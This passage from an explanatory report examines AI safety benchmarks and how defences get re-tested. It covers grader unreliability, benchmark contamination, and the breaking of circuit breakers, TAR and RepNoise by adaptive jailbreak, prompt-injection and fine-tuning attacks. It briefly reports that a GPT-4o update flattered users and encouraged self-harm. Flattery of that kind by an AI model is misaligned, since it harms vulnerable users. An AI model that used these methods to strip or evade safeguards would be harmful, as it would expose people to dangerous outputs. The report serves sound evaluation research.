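| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, human-written attacks | Not complying with harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely track general capability. These include popular tests of "alignment" with human preferences, so a high rank on Chatbot Arena is weak evidence of safety. But on the HarmBench attack tests, more capable chat models did slightly worse, if anything. The charge of safetywashing, or presenting capability gains as safety progress, therefore doesn't fit claims like SafeLM's, which rest on attack success rates, even if those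 claims have other problems.

The scoring rule alone can determine whether a benchmark tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with plain accuracy across chat models. Another, root-mean-square calibration error, had one of only 20.1%. If c is a model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score is the average of

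(p − c)² + p(1 − p),

and lower is better. The first term is the calibration error, while the second shrinks as the model gets more accurate. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, and one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one looks far better.

The percentages are imprecise. With 26 models, chance alone can easily shift a correlation by 20 points, and eight of the 26 belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Some team members had also helped create several of the benchmarks, which gave them a stake in the results. Two of these benchmarks, HarmBench and WMDP, came out as distinct from capability, but a third, ETHICS, did not, which makes favouritism less likely.

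### Does a correlation with capability matter?

A measure can track capability and still matter for safety. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the reason, so this study does not make a TruthfulQA score meaningless. The correlation with capability does undermine the claim that safety work produced the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that properties like truthfulness tend to improve as models do, but they also point out that capability brings its own risks, as the WMDP result suggests, so a better score on one property does not mean a model is less dangerous overall.

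Part of the correlation between safety scores and capability may also arise because the richest developers build the most capable models and do the most safety training. But TruthfulQA scores had a 69.7% correlation with capability even among base models, which have had no safety training.

A group can largely avoid the problem by comparing versions of the same model with and without its method, as Maini and colleagues roughly did for SafeLM. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. They note that the paper introducing BBQ, a bias benchmark, presented one half of it as a reading-comprehension control, but Google DeepMind reported that half as a safety result for its Gemma models. Scores on that half had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

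Ren and colleagues also write that researchers may frame capability work as safety work to appeal to funders. Of the motives they suggest, this one applies directly to universities. They offer no data on how often it happens, and a correlation between benchmarks can't measure that.

Later work broadly supports the worry about labels. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked models in much the same order, but safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they shared a label such as "refusal" or "bias", with correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues caution that the disagreement may reflect how broad these concepts are rather than bad test design. One clear and sensible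 pattern was that models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on answering harmless ones.

They also found that BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason poorly.

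The scoring method also mattered. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two tests ranked models more similarly if both used a grader model, and sharing a label added nothing. When scoring methods were divided more finely, the label mattered somewhat, but less than the method. Refusal tests tend to use graders, so the effects of label and method are hard to separate. However, one multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with other refusal tests.

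Wang and colleagues found that a weak model can also look safe. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, a model that tries to do harm and fails still gets a good safety score. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. University groups mostly release small models, so they could benefit from this scoring without intending to.

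Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. They found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and one R-Judge measure with seven models (ρ = −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (ρ = +0.02). However, AgentHarm scores agreed well with a separate test of harmful compliance (ρ = +0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge), so benchmarks that target the same behaviour can agree.

### How reliable are grader models?

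Most attack success rates depend on a grader model, and researchers usually justify their choice of grader by citing its high agreement with human judgement in earlier tests. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a team based mainly at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, a Montreal AI institute, tested whether that agreement holds when someone is attacking the model.

The team took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and put them to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both directly and using several kinds of attack. A grader called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. The labellers used a five-point scale on which even partial compliance counted as harmful, whether or not the information was correct. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The text gives this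 group as 78%, evidently a slip.)

The team then tested four other graders on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the graders' average accuracy as 53% in one passage and 57% in another. Results varied with the model under test and the type of attack. On answers to direct requests, HarmBench's grader was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. For Llama's answers, the chance that a grader called JailJudge would score a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Combining graders did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

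Grading errors can change which attack looks strongest, and so how robust a model seems. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. That attack makes up to 10,000 tries per request, which gives the grader many chances to mark a failed try as a success.

The "coin flip" in the title needs a qualification, because people labelled only answers that one grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. Suppose a grader correctly clears 900 refusals and flags 100 other answers, of which 22 are harmful. It is right 92% of the time, but it gives an attack success rate of 10% when the true rate is 2.2%. A grader can therefore agree with humans on most answers and still badly inflate the success rate. The design also cannot measure how many harmful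 answers StrongREJECT missed.

Other studies suggest that graders miss many harmful answers. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a grader with two human experts on 270 answers. The grader agreed with them on 86.7%, but it judged 26 harmful answers harmless and flagged only 10 harmless ones. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a grader caught 69% of the answers that a human annotator considered harmful, in a sample weighted towards hard cases, and so understated attack success.

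*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several graders on the same 596 human-labelled answers. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models used as graders had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The two kinds of error combine as follows:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision.

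If half of the 596 answers were harmful, the measured rate would be about 58% with the classifier and less than 4% with the chat model that had the lowest recall. Multiplying the measured rate by precision alone, as the Munich team did, corrects for false alarms but not for misses, so it can only lower the rate.

A paper about a new attack looks better when the grader flags too many responses as harmful, and the release of a "safe" model looks better when the grader flags too few. None of these studies shows that anyone chose a grader for that reason.

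### Old prompts and new ones

A model may also do well on a benchmark because it has effectively seen the questions. Young tested ten safety filters from companies, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and a community project on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Researchers also use such models as graders, and one of the ten, Llama Guard 3, was among the graders in the Munich study.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy on those to 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports drops for the other filters too, but some are misleading. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, so a filter that lets nearly everything through scores higher on the public set. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of accuracy on harmful prompts alone. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless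 new prompts.

| Filter | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts (estimate) | Harmful new prompts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and very large. Llama Guard's 26-point drop disappears because the model caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set.

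One explanation is contamination, meaning that test prompts, or close variants of them, were in the training data. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), developers may scrape a benchmark's files or web pages that discuss it, fine-tune on data that resembles it, or include test items on purpose to raise their scores. Contamination can easily happen by accident, because people paste benchmark prompts into chatbots and their conversations later become training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that prompts from safety evaluations turned up in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and that TruthfulQA questions turned up in UltraFeedback, another popular training set. A university group that fine-tunes on such data could unknowingly train on the benchmark it uses to test its model.

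Young's results fit this explanation but do not prove it, as Young acknowledges. The public prompts often state a harmful aim openly, while many of the new ones sound like business or research questions. One example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), and a filter is arguably right to let it through. Young also wrote the new prompts to get past filters. A better test for memorisation would use new prompts that state harmful aims as openly as the public ones.

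*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap. One filter had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but scored 0.000 on 200 other prompts. Here too, the two sets may contain different kinds of prompts. The 200 prompts came from JailbreakBench, which Young counted as a public benchmark, so whether a test is "new" to a model depends on when developers trained it.

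Groups can check for the simplest kind of contamination, test prompts that appear word for word in the training data, by searching for exact matches. *HARC* (2026), a paper on a safety training method, reports that such a search found no matches with the attack tests, though one training set covered similar topics. Searching for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations, and a group that fine-tunes someone else's model often can't search the original training data.

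### What a reader can infer from one score

Suppose a model card reports an attack success rate of 8% on 100 harmful requests. If the group reported it honestly, the grader flagged answers to eight of the requests under these settings. Even with a perfect grader, the rate on a larger set of similar requests could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. Few papers give such a range. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

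Grader errors widen the range. If only 22% of flagged answers are truly harmful, as in the Munich sample, the true count falls from eight to about two, plus any harmful answers the grader missed. If the grader instead has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.65, the true count is about 11.

Safety benchmark scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same requests, settings and graders. A single score also does not show how the model handles unfamiliar prompts, or how many other benchmarks the group ran but did not report.

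A drop from 40% to 8% on the same base model, with the same prompts and grader, is much better evidence that a method had an effect. But this comparison can also mislead if the method changes how the model writes. The Munich team raises this possibility for circuit breakers, a defence that makes a model produce garbled text in response to harmful requests, but did not test it. A group can make any of these comparisons easier to check by publishing the model's answers for others to regrade.

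## Circuit breakers: a published defence and its re-testing

Groups that propose a safeguard are usually the first to attack it, so the attack success rate they publish depends partly on how hard they tried to break it. Circuit breakers are a well-documented example. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues) introduced the defence in June 2024. Within weeks, outside researchers showed that one of the paper's toughest tests had been too weak, and in 2025 a larger study broke the defence along with eleven others.

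Nine of the ten authors list Gray Swan AI as an affiliation, a security company to which some of SafeLM's authors also belong. Three list Carnegie Mellon University, and three list the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. On the company's website, Zou and colleagues present the method as protection from "strong, unseen adversarial attacks without compromising model capability". A security company has an interest in the defence looking strong, and a NeurIPS paper also brings its authors academic rewards. Nothing in the paper shows that the company's interest affected the tests.

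### How the training works

After ordinary safety training, a model can still produce a harmful answer if someone keeps it from refusing. Zou and colleagues tried to prevent this by disrupting the representations that lead to a harmful answer, whatever the request looks like. A representation is the long list of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text.

They trained a copy of the model and compared it with the original on two sets of text. The first set contains harmful answers, with or without the requests that prompted them. On this set, training tries to minimise

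L_harmful = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)),

where h_old and h_new are the representations of the same text in the original and the copy. The cosine is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If h_old is (3, 4), for example, leaving it unchanged gives a loss of 1, while turning it to (4, −3) gives a loss of 0. The maximum removes any reward for turning the arrow further than that.

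The second set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound harmful and, for one model, refusals. Here the loss is the distance between the two representations, which is zero only if nothing has changed:

L_harmless = ‖h_old − h_new‖.

At step t out of T, training minimises a weighted sum,

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_harmful + α(t/2T) × L_harmless,

where α is a constant. At first all the weight is on the harmful text, and by the last step the two sets count equally. A model trained this way may start a harmful answer and then lapse into gibberish. The training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one data-centre chip.

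Zou and colleagues applied the method to two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Gray Swan released both modified versions and the code in July. The paper also reports results for Cygnet, a version of Llama that combines circuit breakers with other controls.

### What the paper claimed

According to the abstract, the method prevents harmful outputs "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". Zou and colleagues measured attack success rates on HarmBench in ten settings, including one with no attack, and checked the grader's verdicts by hand.

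| Setting | Mistral 7B | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Direct changes to the model's numerical input | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Highest of all ten | 95.0% | 23.3% | 91.2% | 9.6% |

Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. On these figures, the defence was a large improvement, but some of the paper's claims were stronger than the data supported. The abstract says that circuit breakers let a model that also reads images "reliably withstand" manipulated images, but 14.3% of those attacks (19 of 133) still succeeded. The paper also reports a reduction of "roughly two orders of magnitude" for Cygnet, or about a hundredfold, but the average rates of 38.1% and 0.8% differ by a factor of about 48.

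"Unseen" also has a narrow meaning here. Zou and colleagues did not train on particular attacks, but they chose their training settings using attack examples from HarmBench's validation set, which is separate from the test questions. The defence also depended on training on similar kinds of harm. When they trained a version of Llama only on cybercrime, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time on cybercrime requests and 80.1% of the time on misinformation requests. They disclose this and conclude that the training data should resemble the harms one wants to prevent.

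How much the defence increases over-refusal depends on the benchmark. In the paper's test on 500 harmless requests from real conversations, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an outside test from July 2024, found a rise from 4% to 38.5% on a different set of harmless prompts. Those prompts were chosen because they tend to trigger mistaken refusals, so both results can be right.

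### The re-test in Munich

Weeks after the paper appeared, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler of the Technical University of Munich repeated the test that changes the model's numerical input directly instead of its wording. This test requires full access to the model. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on both models, up from 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama in the first evaluation, which had been too weak.

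There was a hint of this in the original results, where the same test succeeded only 80.4% of the time against plain Llama, which had no circuit breakers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe a standard check for such problems in image classifier research in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always win, for instance by replacing it with another image, so if a defence appears to survive, the test is probably faulty. They caution that this check is harder to apply to language models, where even an unlimited attack can fail without a lot of manual work. A surprisingly low success rate is therefore a reason to test harder, but it doesn't prove that the test was faulty.

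Schwinn was well placed to notice the problem, since Zou and colleagues cite one of his earlier papers as the source of this kind of test. He also had some stake in showing that the test works.

The re-test refuted only one of the paper's results. The same attack also defeated ordinary models, so it does not show that circuit breakers made anything worse. The finding matters mainly for open-weight models, because users of a hosted chatbot cannot reach its numerical input. Someone who has the weights could also try to train the safeguard away. The re-test left the other nine rates unchanged. Replacing the two refuted figures with 100% raises the average from 9.8% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 3.8% to 12.9% for Llama, still far below the undefended models. Schwinn and Geisler also credited the authors for releasing the weights and helping with the check.

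But an attacker needs only one attack that works, so the highest success rate matters more than the average across ten attacks. For anyone holding the weights, the highest rate was now 100%. Zou and colleagues had called this kind of attack unrealistically strong, which is a fair reason not to worry much if the defence fails against it. However, they had also used their results on it as a proxy for the worst case, and those results no longer supported the defence.

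The conference version that Zou and colleagues published at NeurIPS later that year still gives 15.7% and 9.6%, and does not cite the re-test. Zou and colleagues presumably knew of it, since the auditors thanked them for their help. They had responded to an earlier criticism from a researcher, who argued online soon after the paper appeared that a simple detector reading the model's representations might work just as well. They added that comparison, and circuit breakers outperformed the better of two detectors, with average rates of 11.2% against 14.3% for Mistral and 3.1% against 6.8% for Llama. So they were willing to revise the paper, at least when the new result was favourable, but it is unclear why they left the other figures unchanged.

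In the same online discussion, one author wrote that the team had never claimed to have solved the problem and had bypassed its own model's defence after about a week of trying. The limitations section of the conference version does not mention this, but it does say that the work covers only single-turn conversations, in which the user makes one request.

### Adaptive evaluation as a standard

Years earlier, researchers working on image classifiers had learned to distrust a defence's first evaluation. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many groups proposed ways to prevent this. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of testing guidelines, that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect". They thought this was largely because security testing is hard.

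The remedy was adaptive evaluation, in which researchers design an attack for each defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Almost all of the defences had come with an adaptive evaluation, but many of these evaluations reused an attack on an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

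Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate for all published defences. They committed to reporting every defence they selected, which rules out reporting only the failures. They also sent their findings to the original authors, and every group agreed that the attacks worked except one that did not reply. The attacks required no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the fault was "methodological rather than technical", and that adaptive testing cannot be automated because each defence needs its own attack.

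*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a later image defence and found it only very slightly robust. The paper urged authors to try as hard as possible to break their own work. It also warned that adaptive evaluations "can contain their own bugs", so testers need to check their attacks as well.

### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that language model researchers had largely forgotten these lessons. Most groups tested their defences on fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 recent defences. Some are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads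 for a user, such as an email.

For most of the 12, the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The stronger evaluation gave the following results.

| Type of defence | Name | Attack success rate on re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Further training | StruQ | 100% |
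| Further training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | defeated in every case |

MELON's two figures show how much adaptation can add. Even the lower one would be a poor result for a security measure, though.

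The result for circuit breakers is more damaging than the one from Munich because this attack used only ordinary text, so it matters even to people who don't hold the weights. Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that learn from known attacks, which is not quite right, since Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers rather than on attempts to obtain them. The defence still failed, but Nasr and colleagues' general lesson about training on old attacks fits it less well than it fits the other two defences in the group.

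The rates show that someone can defeat these defences, but not how easily. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power. Their automated attack on circuit breakers allowed 160 tries for each request, in 32 sessions of five. A defence that stops nearly every try could therefore still look useless on this measure, though it may be worth having against a user's casual attempts. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider filters useful but limited.

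They guarded against grader error by checking every successful attack by hand. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, which covered only prompt injection. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants together succeeded every time. That comparison somewhat favours the participants, since a task counted as a success if any one of several hundred people managed it.

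The study groups defences by technique rather than by developer, so it doesn't allow a clean comparison between universities and companies. Google's Model Armor, Meta's PromptGuard and a detector from Protect AI are at least three of the 12 that came from companies. All three failed more than 90% of the time, so weak defences don't come only from academia. Circuit breakers would be hard to classify as academic or corporate anyway, because its authors came from both universities and companies.

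### Why authors test their own defences gently

The team behind circuit breakers tested the defence weakly despite its expertise in attacking models. Three members had helped write a well-known 2023 paper on attacking chatbots. Another, Maksym Andriushchenko, had co-written a study of adaptive attacks. Schwinn and colleagues report that those attacks achieved success rates of nearly 100%, and cite the study as evidence of how much human effort such testing takes. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defence's designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

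Effort is a more plausible reason. Training a model with circuit breakers took 20 minutes. A serious attempt to defeat the defence means studying it, forming a theory of how it might fail, building an attack, finding out why the attack doesn't work, and trying again. How long this will take is unpredictable. A conference deadline makes it tempting to stop early, although none of these studies measured the effect of deadlines.

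The rewards also favour ending the search for stronger attacks early. Further searching can only raise the highest success rate or leave it unchanged, so it can make the paper less impressive but never more so. Adding attacks that fail lowers an average, though, so a group can reduce its headline figure without trying stronger attacks. In the circuit-breaker paper, the attack success rate against Llama with circuit breakers was exactly zero in two of the ten settings. Without those two, the average would have been 4.8% instead of 3.8%. The difference is small, and both settings are standard attacks that readers would expect to see, but an average over many attacks is generally a poor guide to security.

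Schwinn and colleagues blame the slow progress on image classifiers largely on "a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers". This is an informed opinion, but Tramèr and colleagues provide some firmer evidence about what reviewers reward, because all 13 of the defences they defeated had passed peer review at a leading conference. Reviewers had evidently not required a test strong enough to reveal the problem. NeurIPS acknowledges in its checklist for authors that they may fear reviewers will treat honesty about limitations as grounds for rejection, and it promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise such honesty.

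Even so, Zou and colleagues do not seem to have avoided difficult tests. They added three strong attacks of their own to the standard set, including the one that later undid their result, and they released what others needed to check it. If they had wanted only a low number, they could have left that attack out of the table, and Schwinn and Geisler would have had nothing to correct. An honest mistake under time pressure explains the episode at least as well as a wish to look good.

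Nasr and colleagues recommend that academics spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try. Schwinn and colleagues want simpler, more measurable goals and leaderboards run by the research community. The two proposals conflict somewhat. A leaderboard needs a fixed set of attacks so that its scores are comparable, but Nasr and colleagues warn that if groups treated any such set as a target, they would build defences that stop those attacks and little else.

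For now, much of the checking depends on a few people. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2019 guidelines and the re-tests from 2020 and 2025, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both re-tests. Most of the 2025 study's authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Like the critics of imitation models, these researchers can gain from showing that a popular method fails, so they have an incentive to find the strongest attack.

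## Tamper-resistant safeguards: claims about weights that anyone can modify

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to stop harmful answers however a user words the request. But anyone who has a model's weights can retrain the model instead of rewording the request. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples, have repeatedly undone even the best safety training.

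A company that hosts a chatbot can also filter its answers, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad model. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Users can also switch off any filter supplied with open weights, which leaves only the safeguards inside the model. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of those, so the practical goal is to make tampering difficult.

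A claim of tamper resistance therefore means little without a stated attacker and budget. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare such a claim to the rating of a safe. A "TL-15" rating means only that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Training against simulated tampering

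The best-known attempt is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al.) introduced in August 2024. The 15 authors came from several universities, the Center for AI Safety and Gray Swan AI, and six had also worked on circuit breakers. They wrote in the abstract that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

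The main version of TAR tries to keep a model from using knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The team measured this knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test related expertise rather than dangerous instructions. Each has four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

Tamirisa and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B and first gave it an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text. They then ran 750 rounds of tamper-resistance training. In each round, they simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model for up to 64 steps, checked how much hazardous ability had come back, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In symbols, with θ for the weights, training looks for the θ that minimises

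λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after simulated tampering, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. The constants λ balance the two goals. The team set λ_TR to 3 or 4, depending on the subject, and λ_retain to 1.

The second loss, L_retain, protects harmless abilities. It adds the model's prediction error on harmless text to the squared distance between its current representations of that text and those it had before the tamper-resistance training. The first loss, L_TR, is the negative of the entropy of the tampered model's predictions on hazardous text. If the model gives the possible next words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

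H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If there are only four possible words, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has an entropy of 1.39, while one that gives a single word 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.17. Maximising entropy therefore pushes the tampered model towards guessing at random.

An earlier approach maximised the attacker's training error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply during the first few simulated steps and then fell again, so an attacker who kept training would have succeeded. When they used entropy instead, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

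The table gives results from the revised paper. The last column is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. Most of the attacks are 500 steps long.

| Subject and model | General knowledge | Hazardous questions, before tampering | Hazardous questions, after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
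| Chemical security, undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On biosecurity, the best earlier method did about as well as TAR before tampering, with an accuracy of 29.9%, but its accuracy rose to 61.3% afterwards. TAR was clearly an advance on this test, but it lowered general accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average. Since guessing alone would score 25%, the biosecurity version lost about 30% of the knowledge that the general knowledge test can detect.

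Tamirisa and colleagues disclose another limitation in an appendix. Where TAR kept hazardous accuracy low after tampering, general accuracy was low too, which left the attacker with a broken model. They argue that this is the attacker's problem, but an honest user whose training data happened to contain some hazardous text could end up with a broken model too.

TAR did less for refusals. After tampering, the attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for ordinary Llama. With circuit breakers it was 84.8%, worse than with no added defence, although circuit breakers were not designed to survive retraining.

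Another experiment shows how much TAR's resistance depended on which attacks were simulated in training. An early version had failed against one type of attack, so the team added a 64-step version of that attack to the training. Accuracy after 500-step attacks of that type fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably took this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. The result also suggests that resistance was much weaker against attacks left out of training, and an attacker can choose one of those.

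### Representation noising

*Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise, a competing method slightly older than TAR. RepNoise aims to remove the information that a model needs to produce harmful answers. It pushes the model's representations of harmful text towards random noise at every layer, raises the model's prediction error on that text, and keeps its error on harmless text low. The paper calls the method "effective even when attackers have access to the weights".

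Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama 2 7B with a classifier that scores answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Six fine-tuning attacks raised the ordinary model's average score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, and general abilities hardly changed. They acknowledge in a footnote, but not in the paper's title, that stronger attacks with a thorough search over settings can still succeed.

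Tamirisa and colleagues included RepNoise in their comparison a few months later and found an attack success rate of 74.5% after tampering. In this case, their obvious interest in beating a competitor led to a useful outside test.

### The re-test at Princeton and Google

In a December 2024 preprint, Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise and the biosecurity version of TAR. They used each team's released weights and mostly kept to the kinds of attack that team had said its defence could withstand. They did not test TAR's refusal version because its developers had reported only a marginal benefit.

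Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks on RepNoise with the original code, changing only the random order of the training examples, which the original evaluation had kept fixed. The published scores fell within the range of their five runs, so the original results were reproducible. But in two of the three settings, the worst run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack.

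TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks on it. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third partly succeeded, bringing accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%.

An attacker can repeat the training and keep the best result, so the formula for repeated tries applies here too. If a defence survives two runs in three, the chance that at least one of five independent runs breaks it is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%. In an evaluation with one run per attack, the defence would still usually appear to work.

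Other small changes also affected the results. The attacks worked more reliably with a widely used training program than with the teams' own code, and a slight change to the training settings made an unreliable attack on TAR succeed consistently. For the first released version of TAR, Qi and colleagues raised accuracy from about 25% to more than 45% without retraining the model, by presenting the questions in Llama's usual chat format and reading the full answers.

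This last result suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. So does another experiment, in which fine-tuning TAR on data unrelated to weapons largely restored its accuracy on the hazardous questions. Fine-tuning RepNoise on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour, though some of the researchers who ran the re-test had built or selected these examples in earlier work because they weaken safety training. Qi and colleagues conclude that developers should be cautious about claiming that a model has "unlearned" something.

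They also objected to how Tamirisa and colleagues reported their results. The original paper averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one approach on one dataset. Only two of the 28 used a common form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, and both broke the defence. As with circuit breakers, an average can hide the attacks that matter most. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be about 28%, which would look like a complete success.

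The critics had their own stakes. Peter Henderson, one of the senior authors, had earlier proposed a similar method, and Tamirisa and colleagues had presented TAR as an improvement on it. Two of his co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also took part in the 2025 re-test of twelve defences. However, Qi and colleagues checked their work with both original teams, released their code, and wrote that the two defences might still raise an attacker's costs.

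### What the TAR team changed

Tamirisa and colleagues last revised their paper in February 2025 and explained two mistakes in an appendix. The supposedly harmless data they had used to preserve general abilities contained a lot of hazardous material, which caused the weakness to the chat format. The weakness disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained the model. Qi and colleagues confirmed this, but found that the new version had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

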